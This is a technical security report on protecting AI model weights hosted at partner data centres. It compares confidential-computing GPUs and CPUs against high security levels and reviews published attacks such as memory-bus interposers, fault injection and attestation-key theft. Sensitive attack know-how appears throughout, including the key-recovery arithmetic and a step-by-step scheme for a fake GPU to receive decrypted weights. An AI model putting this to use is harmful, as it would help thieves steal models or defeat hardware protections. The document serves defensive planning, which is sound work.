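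The draft's main adversary is an OC5 attacker, equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. One of the draft's primary uses is to protect an AI company that is close to fully automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to steal such a company's models, because a model that can do AI research could help its holder build better ones. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 can therefore ask whether it is close to fully automating its research.

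The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and keeps the catalogue's numbering. Four controls are especially relevant to weights on a partner's GPUs. The last column compares them with NVIDIA's published description of Blackwell.

| Control | Requirement for the accelerator | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| SR-9 | Tamper protection wherever confidential data is in plaintext | Not met: NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
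| SC-8(1) | Encrypted links between accelerators, and data that stays encrypted from its origin to the accelerator | Partly met: NVLink is encrypted, but the CPU decrypts the weights before the GPU receives them |
| SC-28(3) | Dedicated key storage that the host cannot access, with an identity key installed at manufacture | Partly met: the GPU has a fused identity key, but the driver on the CPU also holds session keys |
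| SC-49 | Memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host cannot override | Not met: isolation depends on the CPU's TEE |

SR-9 is the control furthest from current products. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for the compute cores and for any accelerator memory that holds plaintext, which on Hopper and Blackwell includes the HBM. They consider it too narrow to protect only the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware, because the compute cores have to work on unencrypted data, which makes them an attractive target. If a future GPU encrypted its HBM, less of the chip would need tamper protection, but the compute cores still would.

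The draft does not prescribe a mechanism for SR-9. The accelerator has to detect tampering. Its response may include erasing the data, but this is optional, so a buyer who wants automatic erasure would have to specify it. A companion control, SR-9(1), extends anti-tamper measures to the chip's design and manufacture.

Thiergart and colleagues conclude that commercial accelerators fall short of SL5. Their example is Blackwell, which falls short because it relies on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and code verification. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Current products also lack a defence against composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines individually permitted operations to extract data.

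The draft describes two promising approaches to composition attacks. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the developer does not have to trust the CPU, and the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of operations. A developer could instead run only combined operations that it has already verified cannot leak data. This does not need the chip maker's cooperation, but it may make the software more complex. Both approaches address a hostile host and would not stop someone from probing the chip.

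Chip makers have to build these features into the silicon, so developers need to request them while a chip is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

RAND has become more optimistic about SL5 since 2024. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), organisations could already use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design uses strict partitioning, one-way data links and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A partner could not reach SL5 by installing confidential-computing GPUs in an ordinary data centre, because the design requires a purpose-built facility.

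### Four attackers at a partner site

The OC classes group attackers mainly by resources, and apart from insiders, the attackers in OC1 to OC3 start with no access to the organisation. At a partner site, physical access matters as much as money, so the matrix below describes four attackers by both. RAND does not define these attackers, so the entries are planning assumptions, and the last column gives RAND's closest OC class.

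| Attacker | Access | Time | Equipment | Willingness to destroy chips | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Enters the server room and opens machines during normal work | Minutes to hours per visit | Hand tools and small ready-made devices | Low: a dead GPU attracts attention | OC3, as an insider |
| Operator with a laboratory | Controls the servers and can take them out of service | Months | Signal analysers, custom interposers, fault-injection and chip-opening tools | Moderate: can record losses as ordinary failures | OC3, or OC4 for a large company |
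| Implant | Alters hardware or firmware before delivery | Brief access, then the server's working life | Custom electronics or modified firmware | Low for the delivered chips, which must keep working | OC4 |
| State service | Any of the above, through recruitment, legal pressure or covert entry | A year or more | Specialist chip laboratories and unpublished methods | High | OC4, or OC5 for a top priority |

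A technician's own budget is a poor measure of what attack they could carry out, because someone else may have paid for the equipment. The main constraints on the technician are the length of the visit and the need to leave the server working.

A data-centre operator has far fewer constraints. Many operators could assign ten specialists to an attack for several months and spend $1 million on it. A large cloud company could also match the staff and budget of an OC4 operation, but not its legal protection or its access to communications networks.

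An attacker's willingness to destroy chips matters because a frontier model is spread across several GPUs. An attacker who reads HBM by opening packages would have to succeed at least six times to get a trillion one-byte weights from B200s. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in some model designs, so fewer successes might be enough. An attacker who steals the decryption key avoids this problem, because one key can decrypt the whole weights file.

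The implant row is the hardest to match to an attacker class. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a score of 4 for compromising an organisation's services and equipment, but that category includes software and office equipment as well as servers. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated hardware compromise as much harder than software compromise for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence. OC4 is a reasonable match for an implant custom-made for an AI server, though a well-funded criminal group might manage something simpler.

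To reach SL3, a developer has to stop the technician and an operator with an OC3 budget. SL4 adds the larger operator, custom implants and standard state operations, and SL5 adds a state's top-priority operations.

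## Testing the design against a technician with brief access

A data-centre technician with a badge and a repair ticket can open a server and handle a memory module without arousing suspicion. They have only minutes with each machine, carry only small devices and must leave the server working. They may also have an accomplice among the operator's system administrators, who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor and can run programs on the machine after the technician has left.

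### What the GPU stops

The GPU holds up well against this attacker, who gets no weights from a PCIe recorder, the management controller or the debug port.

Stealing parts doesn't work either. The weights file on the disks is encrypted. A GPU's HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and an H100 erases whatever is left when it resets to change its confidential mode, so a technician who moves the card to their own machine doesn't get the weights.

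Hopper's plaintext NVLink traffic is more exposed, but a repair visit leaves little time to modify the circuit board and tap it.

The server's ordinary memory modules are much easier to reach. A technician can fit a thin, prebuilt interposer between a module and its socket.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Since 2024, researchers have published five attacks on server memory that each need at most about $1,000 of equipment. Researchers previously thought that spying on the memory bus was expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that it was possible, and Chuang and colleagues cite that paper as the source for a cost of around $170,000.

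| Attack | Year | Demonstrated on | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an Intel attestation key, and of a signing key from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
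| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Control of protected memory and forged attestation on TDX |

The BadRAM attack needs no interposer. Every memory module has a small configuration chip that stores the module's size, which the computer reads. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the stored size so that the processor treated the module as larger than it was. Two addresses then led to the same physical location. The processor protected one address, but the host could reach the data through the other. heise online (*BadRAM*) reported that the attack affected both Intel and AMD in principle but gave attackers more options on AMD's server processors. Both companies have since released software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

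**Battering RAM** gets around a startup check for duplicate addresses. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine boots and creates the duplicates later. SecurityWeek put the cost at $50. The attack works on DDR4, which is older than the DDR5 memory in current servers.

**WireTap** reads memory traffic without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to work out the key that a machine uses to prove it is running SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that they built the interposer from second-hand electronics. An attacker with the key could run the code unprotected and still, as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

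TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 in October 2025. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers, which capture digital signals. Intel lists the affected DDR5 platforms as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, so a partner cannot avoid the problem by buying a recent Intel server.

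*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". Three minutes is plausible for fitting the interposer, but misleading about how easily a technician could carry out the whole attack unnoticed. The equipment was bulky, and the researchers had to slow the memory bus so that their old analysers could keep up. A logic analyser wired to an open server is hard to explain in a busy machine room, but it would attract less attention in a repair area, with a server that is officially out of service.

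### How repeated ciphertext exposes a key

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory with a form of AES whose output depends on the encryption key, the physical address and the data. The key stays the same while a virtual machine runs, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this deterministic encryption as a major root cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

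A toy example shows the problem. Suppose a program uses one memory address to store numbers from 0 to 3. Its startup routine, which anyone can read, writes 0, 1, 2 and 3 there in order. Someone watching the bus records four ciphertexts:

| Known value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8F |
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | C4 |
| 3 | 5B |

Later the program writes three secret numbers to the same address, and the observer sees 21, 21 and 5B. The observer looks these up in the dictionary they have built and finds that the secret is 1, 1, 3, without breaking AES or knowing the encryption key.

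A dictionary works only when the data has few possible values. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 one-byte weights have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, so nobody could read a whole model off the memory bus this way. Cryptographic keys are easier targets, because some programs process them in small pieces.

Intel's attestation software does this when it signs. For each signature, it picks a secret random number, *k*, and multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by *k*. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then cuts *k* into short pieces and uses each to select a table entry. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* has 64 pieces. The entries are public, so Chuang and colleagues could match ciphertexts to them as the software filled the table. They then watched which entry the software selected at each step and reconstructed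 *k*.

Knowing *k* for one signature is enough to calculate the private key, *d*. In ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is a hash of the signed message and all the arithmetic is modulo a public number. The attacker knows *r*, *s*, *h* and now *k*, so they can rearrange the equation:

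*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate".

AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from recording the bus. On a Zen 5 processor with the feature, the researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The OpenSSL code was "constant-time", meaning it was written to resist attacks that measure how long each step takes.

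### From a stolen CPU key to the model weights

Chuang and colleagues stole the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel's software. An Intel machine uses this key to certify the keys that sign its attestation reports. Someone who has it can certify their own signing key and produce TDX reports that describe any software they like, on a computer with no TEE.

TEE.fail undermined GPU attestation without anyone opening a GPU. Once the CPU's evidence was false, an attacker could pass attestation with a genuine report from another computer's GPU. Chuang and colleagues tested this on two applications, a notebook server and a language-model interface. Both used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software inside TDX.

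To steal model weights this way, a thief would also need the encrypted weights file and a connection to the developer's key service. An administrator at the partner site could supply both.

If the developer's policy accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine, an attacker could buy one and extract its attestation key at home instead of stealing a key from the partner's servers. The technician's few minutes per visit would then not be a constraint. A developer can prevent this by listing the individual processors that may receive the weights. The attacker would then have to extract a key from a listed machine.

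Protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers share a master key inside SGX. They extracted the private key that one computer used for key exchange and used it to obtain the master key. A model server receives its weight-decryption key similarly, encrypted with a temporary public key from the virtual machine. The matching private key could also be vulnerable, depending on how the software uses it.

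Attackers may also be able to redirect a connection after a genuine attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that secures web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server while diverting the client's data to a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. A developer who delivers keys over attested TLS should check the design for the same weakness.

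### DDRop in 2026

TEE.fail's bulky equipment made it poorly suited to a short visit. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack using a compact interposer that runs at the full speed of DDR5 and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per set in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The team has published the design files and firmware, so someone buying the parts would not have to repeat the research.

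DDRop uses an interposer to drop selected memory writes. The interposer causes an error in a write command and suppresses the warning that the memory module would normally send. The module discards the command, and the processor continues as though the write had succeeded. When the processor reads that address again, it gets the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The processor cannot check the data's freshness, meaning whether it is current.

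On TDX, the team used this to take over page tables, which determine the physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new page table by writing empty entries into it. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps entries the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address, and this step works every time.

In TDX's default mode, the attacker can go on to corrupt the settings of someone else's confidential virtual machine and turn on its debug mode. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host can then copy the machine's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, leaving the attestation status unchanged.

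This attack would probably let an accomplice steal a model developer's weights. The accomplice could copy them while the confidential virtual machine (VM) loads the model, or use the VM's session keys to decrypt recorded PCIe traffic to the GPU.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents this tampering with other people's virtual machines. Developers should require it, but it doesn't stop DDRop entirely. With or without it, an attacker can start their own virtual machine and overwrite its launch measurement, the record of the software it started with. The CPU then signs a report that identifies the attacker's machine as running the developer's approved image.

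This forgery is harder to catch than TEE.fail's because the CPU is genuine. The CPU may be on the developer's list of approved processors and may have a real GPU attached. The draft rule from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff requires proof that the CPU, guest software and GPUs belong together. It would not catch this forgery, because they do belong together and only the description of the software is false.

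The team demonstrated the forged launch measurement on Intel TDX. DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but that is not evidence that it can forge AMD's attestation in the same way.

### What the administrator contributes

The technician needs control of some of the server's software to use these devices. De Meulemeester and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. TEE.fail has a similar requirement because its interposer could monitor only one memory channel, and a TDX server needs at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on that one channel and to pause the protected program at the right moments. Without this control, a technician would record only a small part of the traffic and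 struggle to interpret it.

Separating the two jobs therefore makes the attack harder, though one person might still do both. A technician who takes a server out of service can start it with their own operating system. The attestation key belongs to the machine, not to the customer using it, so the theft could happen before the developer's virtual machine arrives. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal gives the developer control of the host during its tenancy, but that alone does not rule out an earlier theft.

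The administrator may not need the technician. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. At startup, a security processor inside the CPU sets up a table that records who owns each page of memory. The attacker changes the chip's internal routing so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but the real table remains uninitialised. A malicious hypervisor can then read and alter confidential virtual machines or forge their attestation reports.

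*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a more lasting compromise of Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors. The attack runs code on the security processor and extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD ties those keys to firmware versions so that an outdated machine cannot be passed off as an updated one, but someone with the seed can calculate the key for any version, including a fully patched one. A developer's key-release policy should reject Milan processors, because a firmware update cannot make a stolen seed secret again.

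These software attacks are within the threat model that AMD advertises, unlike the interposers. The developer can expect AMD to treat them as defects.

### NVIDIA's promise and the CPU makers' replies

TEE.fail and DDRop show that the Intel and AMD processors they targeted do not meet NVIDIA's goal of stopping interposers on DDR memory. The GPU did not malfunction in either case.

Both CPU makers continue to exclude such attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a reported attack that makes two addresses share one memory location.

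Intel and AMD's position has some logic, because they designed these features for data centres, where the operator is supposed to control who opens the servers. A hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company may reasonably trust that company's guards while using a TEE to protect itself from other customers and from software administrators. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but object that many applications use TEEs precisely because the operator isn't trusted. A developer with weights at a partner site is often in that situation.

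For this decision, a developer should treat server memory as unprotected against interposers, regardless of NVIDIA's white paper. That assumption could change only after the CPU maker announces a specific product that resists interposers.

### Possible fixes and their costs

Intel's consumer version of SGX protected memory better than the later server version. It changed the encryption on every write, so repeated values did not produce repeated ciphertexts, and it checked memory for tampering and replay. Intel dropped that design when it moved SGX to servers and raised the amount of memory SGX could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* says performance was part of the reason for discontinuing the consumer version.

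A server processor would need three kinds of protection to stop all the attacks described here:

| Protection | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness per write | Mixes a changing number into each encryption | The dictionaries in WireTap and TEE.fail | Restoring an old block together with its old number | Storage and memory traffic for the numbers |
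| Integrity protection | Stores a cryptographic tag with each block | Altered data | Dictionaries, and old data with its old tag | Storage and checking time for the tags |
| Replay protection | Keeps a trusted record of each block's latest version | Old data, including the writes that DDRop drops | Dictionaries, unless the version number also changes the encryption | Extra memory reads, which increase with memory size |

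Replay protection is the hardest to scale. The processor cannot keep a version number for every block inside the chip, so it stores the numbers in ordinary memory and protects them with a tree of further numbers. Only the top of the tree stays on the chip. If each entry covers eight entries below it and memory blocks are 64 bytes, 512 MB requires eight levels and 1 TB requires twelve. The processor may have to check several levels to read a block, although it can cache entries it has used recently. Version numbers alone can add about 11% to storage and bandwidth, as in the earlier SGX figures.

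A processor could reduce this overhead by giving full protection only to attestation software, page tables and cryptographic keys, which take up much less space than a model. This would protect what TEE.fail and DDRop target. The weights would still pass through less protected memory on their way to the GPU, but a dictionary is of little use against them.

Existing servers will not get these protections through an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption engine with new microcode, the low-level instructions that a processor loads at startup. The researchers therefore expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Even with a new encryption engine, an observer could still see which memory locations a program uses, because standard memory modules need to receive addresses in plaintext. These addresses are unlikely to expose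 weights, since a server loads them in a predictable order, but they can expose secrets in programs whose memory accesses depend on private data.

For now, the available remedy is to decide which machines to trust before accepting their attestation. Chuang and colleagues describe doing this by verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre or by approving individual CPUs. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines. These approaches all help against a stranger who extracts a key from a machine at home.

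They help much less against a technician at the partner site, who works on machines that the developer has already approved. A sensible policy would suspend a server's approval whenever someone opens the server, and restore it only after a trusted person has inspected the memory slots. Inspection would not be enough if the technician could have extracted an attestation key, because the technician may have removed the interposer and the stolen key would still work. In that case, the developer should stop accepting that CPU until Intel has replaced its attestation key and the verifier rejects the old one.

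## Testing it against an operator with a hardware laboratory

An operator that owns the machines avoids most of the limits that a visiting technician faces. It can take a server out of service, record the job as a repair and keep the machine on a laboratory bench for months. It controls the power supply, clock and cooling. It can practise on spare GPUs of the same model as those that will hold the weights, and can destroy some of them in the process. It also has the encrypted weights file, administrator access to the host and a working connection to the developer's key service.

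The attacks on server memory become easier too, because an operator with a private laboratory doesn't have to hide TEE.fail's bulky equipment. An operator that wanted the weights would probably attack the CPU first. The GPU's resistance to physical attack becomes decisive only if the CPU makers block those attacks, but a developer who plans to leave weights at a partner site for years has to consider attacks on both chips.

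### When a ruined chip is only an expense

Gu and colleagues exclude attacks on the GPU's package because its dense construction makes them difficult and because they are likely to destroy the chip. The risk of destroying the chip is a good reason to rule out a technician, who has to leave a working server behind, but a weak reason to rule out an operator who has a stock of GPUs and can replace a ruined chip and learn from the failure. The attacks are still technically difficult for that operator, but how difficult depends on which secret the operator wants.

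The identity key is stored in fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets once and that keep their values without power, so an operator can attack them at any time, even before the developer sends any weights. The weights are in HBM, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the operator has to read them while the chip is running or very quickly after it loses power. If the chip dies, its share of the weights is lost. The operator could load the model onto another server and try again, though repeated requests for the decryption key might make the developer suspicious.

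*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on AI chips, notes that some GPU threat models treat HBM as trusted because it is inside the package. This reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who opens the package, and the review describes methods for doing that.

### Disturbing a security processor

Many modern chips contain a security processor, a small computer that starts first, checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and protects the secret keys. Fault injection makes this processor malfunction at a chosen moment. A chip calculates correctly only within a certain range of voltage, clock speed and temperature, so a very brief drop in voltage can make it skip an instruction. If that instruction was part of the signature check, the chip may accept firmware that the attacker wrote. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can target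 a part of the chip more precisely, but they require more sophisticated equipment.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes voltage fault attacks on three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, ending with Milan. The equipment cost about $42. A small controller briefly lowered the voltage while the security processor was checking a public key, then reset the machine if the attempt failed.

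On Milan, even the best settings worked only 0.129% of the time, or about once in 775 attempts. But each attempt took only a few seconds, so the average wait for a success was 46.5 minutes. Before the researchers had refined the settings, the first success took less than six hours on every processor they tested, so an operator could make even an unreliable attack work by leaving it running overnight.

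The researchers then installed firmware that let the host decrypt a protected virtual machine's memory. They demonstrated this on Rome, which precedes Milan and has an older form of AMD's protection. The altered firmware did not change the virtual machine's measurement, so the machine would still have passed attestation. Buhren and colleagues also describe a similar, earlier attack on Intel processors, VoltPillager, which injected voltage faults into programs protected by SGX.

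Tegra is NVIDIA's line of processors for cars, games consoles and other devices. Several researchers independently used voltage faults to read protected startup code from the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on its successor, the X2, that reactivated a hidden startup program NVIDIA uses for testing and disables before sale. This let the researchers run their own code with the highest privileges and extract keys that decrypt later startup software. NVIDIA reproduced the experiment and confirmed that the weakness affected the X2 and earlier Tegra chips. It said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

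Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the security researcher Amber Katze had broken secure boot, the process that checks startup software, on the X2, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2016. An attacker needs physical access to the device's USB port. NVIDIA can change only a little of the chip's built-in startup code after manufacture, so a weakness there can last as long as the chip stays in use.

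Researchers have not published a comparable attack on the security processors in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The Tegra results concern older chips for a different market, and NVIDIA knew about them before it launched the H100 in 2022. It may well have added countermeasures to the H100 and Blackwell. However, NVIDIA makes no promise about fault injection in its threat model for these GPUs, and their firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot easily check for countermeasures.

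Fault injection could break the guarantee, stated by Nertney and Mandakolathur, that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". Gu and colleagues found evidence that a single security engine, SEC2, both sets up the protected region of GPU memory and produces the attestation report. An operator that could run its own code on SEC2 might be able to give the host access to the HBM while still sending the developer a clean report. It could then copy the weights out over PCIe without opening the package. Failed attempts would happen while the GPU was starting up, before any weights arrived, so the developer would probably not notice them.

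### Extracting an identity key from one chip

An attacker who controls a security processor can also extract the secrets behind the chip's identity. Buhren and colleagues extracted these secrets from AMD processors and derived the keys that sign attestation reports. As proof, they used the keys to sign the title of their paper. An operator can extract a key from one processor in its laboratory and use it to forge reports on another machine, which then receives the weights.

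*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* shows how an attacker could recover a chip's secret seed by sacrificing the chip. In one version of its attack on Milan, the attacker permanently sets one fuse at a time, restarting the machine each time to check whether the attestation key has changed. The seed has 256 bits, so at five minutes per restart the process would take about 21 hours. By the end, every fuse that held the seed has the same value, so the processor can no longer produce its original attestation key, but the attacker can calculate that key on any computer.

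An operator might also obtain a key by measuring a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Lee and colleagues note that GPUs perform so many calculations in parallel that an observer often sees only aggregate patterns. This makes individual weights hard to recover. A security processor does much less at once when it signs a report, so its key may be an easier target.

#### How a fake GPU could receive the weights

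On an NVIDIA GPU, the identity key is in fuses that only SEC2 can read, according to Gu and colleagues. Nobody has published an extraction of this key from a data-centre GPU. If an operator managed it, one key could be enough to steal a whole model:

1. The operator connects a device that imitates a GPU to an approved server.
2. The device produces an attestation report containing the measurements that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware, and uses the stolen key to make the signatures valid.
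3. The verifier accepts the report, and the key service releases the weight-decryption key to the confidential virtual machine.
4. The driver in the virtual machine agrees on session keys with the fake GPU and sends it the weights. The device decrypts and saves them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 TEE designs for accelerators in *SoK*. Their threat model includes an attacker who redirects the victim's work to an unexpected or emulated device. The CPU's protections could work perfectly throughout such an attack.

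Imitating a GPU well enough to satisfy NVIDIA's proprietary driver would take considerable engineering. But the fake would only have to keep the driver working until the weights arrived, not run the model. If the model were split across several GPUs, one fake would receive only its share of the weights, but the operator could repeat the process for the other shares.

A stolen CPU key is more useful still, because the operator would not need to build a fake GPU.

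#### What revocation can do

A list of approved chips stops an operator from using a key from an unlisted spare, but not a key from a listed chip. A verifier could also look for the same identity in two places at once, but the operator could avoid detection by keeping the original chip switched off.

Revocation marks a key's certificate as invalid, so a verifier that checks for revoked certificates will reject the key. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. Security researchers usually report their attacks to the manufacturer, but an operator that has extracted a key has good reason not to.

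Even revoking a key promptly may be too late. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate of 10 GB per second between a CPU and a B200. At that rate, a trillion one-byte weights take about 100 seconds to transfer. Revoking the key afterwards prevents further deliveries but doesn't recover the weights already copied.

Manufacturers cannot always revoke a key, and they may not act when they learn of an attack. AMD's original attestation key never changed, and Buhren and colleagues say that nobody could revoke it. Its versioned replacement doesn't solve the problem if a thief has the underlying seed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a seed extraction in 2026, and AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack relied on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. A developer should therefore keep its own list of rejected chips and models rather than wait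 for the manufacturer.

### Opening the package to reach the HBM

Chip makers open and diagnose failed chips with ion beams that remove material in very thin layers, fine probes that touch individual wires, and optical instruments that detect activity in the circuits. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that attackers can use such equipment to read logic and memory. Lee and colleagues add that probing can reveal the values in specific memory locations or on internal connections, and that researchers have recovered an entire chip design by removing and photographing the chip's layers. A well-funded operator could buy these tools or pay a specialist laboratory.

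No published experiment has used them to read model weights from the HBM of a data-centre GPU. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, most if not all of the recent physical attacks on language-model systems involved ordinary single-chip processors. The paper calls future attacks on systems that combine several chips in one package "equally realistic". That is a prediction, and HBM presents some particular difficulties:

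- **The chip has to keep running.** HBM needs continuous power to hold its contents. The GPU also needs heavy cooling, and the cooling equipment covers much of the surface that an attacker would want to reach.
- **The wiring is dense.** Each HBM stack has more than a thousand data lines, which run inside the package. A few probes would capture only a small part of the traffic.
- **The operator has to succeed repeatedly.** Each GPU holds only a share of a frontier model's weights.

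The operator has one advantage because the GPU reads the same weights on every pass through the model. In principle, the operator could record a few data lines at a time and combine the recordings over several weeks, but it would risk destroying the chip each time it moved the probes.

Controlling the cooling might help an operator carry out a cold boot attack, because cold memory cells keep their contents longer after losing power. The H100's memory erasure is an obstacle, and the operator can't simply unplug an HBM stack and read it in another machine.

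Reading the HBM directly is therefore the least likely of these attacks, even for an operator willing to lose GPUs. Stealing one attestation key could give the operator the whole model, and there is much better evidence that this method works. NVIDIA's exclusion of package attacks matters more for the small circuits that hold the GPU's identity than for the HBM.

### What attestation leaves out about location

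The same attestation report could come from a server in a guarded data centre or from a machine on a lab bench with probes attached. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the CPU makers' threat model, which assumes a trustworthy data centre although the attestation contains no evidence of one.

Several schemes try to supply that evidence:

- **Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE).** In Intel's scheme, the data-centre provider signs a token stating that a particular machine is part of its inventory. The CPU puts the same machine identity in its attestation reports, so a verifier can compare the two. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider this simple but note that it does not check the host's software.
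- **Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA).** Rezabek and colleagues compare the CPU's report with a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that the provider certifies. On bare-metal servers, DCEA also checks the hypervisor. The team built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements that the scheme needs.
- **A shared registry.** The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public list of machines that several members have checked through audits and visits. zkVerify (2025), which describes the registry on its blog, says that no single group can change an entry alone.
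- **Location sensors.** *GeoW* (2025), a draft internet standard, combines a host's TPM with readings from trusted sensors to prove that the machine is within a geographic boundary.

These schemes stop a stranger from pretending to be a cloud company, but they do much less against the cloud company itself. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware and to issue honest certificates. A developer worried about a partner would therefore be relying on that partner's own assurances about its facility when using POE or DCEA.

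The evidence can also go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data centre, and the machine would keep passing the check until its token expired or the provider updated its inventory. Short-lived tokens help against an employee who steals a machine, but a dishonest provider can issue new ones. The provider may not even have to take the machine off site, because a machine in a laboratory down the corridor would still pass a location sensor's check.

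The shared registry is the most promising of these schemes against a dishonest operator, because people from outside the company visit and inspect the machine. However, each visit shows the machine's condition only on that day. POE and DCEA depend on the CPU's report, so the developer needs separate proof that the GPU is attached to that CPU.

Proof of Cloud is still worth requiring. It narrows the list of suspects to a named company that the developer can audit and sue.

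### What a large operator has to lose

An operator that can attack a chip may still choose not to. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack. If customers learned that a large cloud company had opened GPUs to steal a model, they would have reason to doubt all its other promises about their data. The contract also gives the developer legal remedies, and outside auditors may ask why servers spent weeks in a laboratory.

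A company would also need several people to divert the servers, run the laboratory work, control the host and send the requests to the key service. Other staff may have to explain missing GPUs. Any of them could refuse or report the plan. If ten people were involved and each independently had a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be about 40%.

This is a good argument, but it depends on the operator expecting to get caught. The attestation report doesn't show that a key has been stolen, and an operator can record ruined chips as ordinary failures. The developer might recognise its model if the operator sold access to it, but probably not if the operator used it privately.

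The company's incentives also differ from those of its employees. A few people in a repair laboratory could steal a model for themselves, against their employer's interests. They would have a legitimate reason to own the equipment, and they might need fewer accomplices than a company-wide operation because fault injection is largely automatic once it is set up. After they extracted a key, one administrator might be able to complete the theft.

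Reputation is a weaker safeguard when the operator is small or close to bankruptcy, and it may not protect the developer at all if a state compels the operator to cooperate. An operator that develops competing models also has more to gain from the theft.

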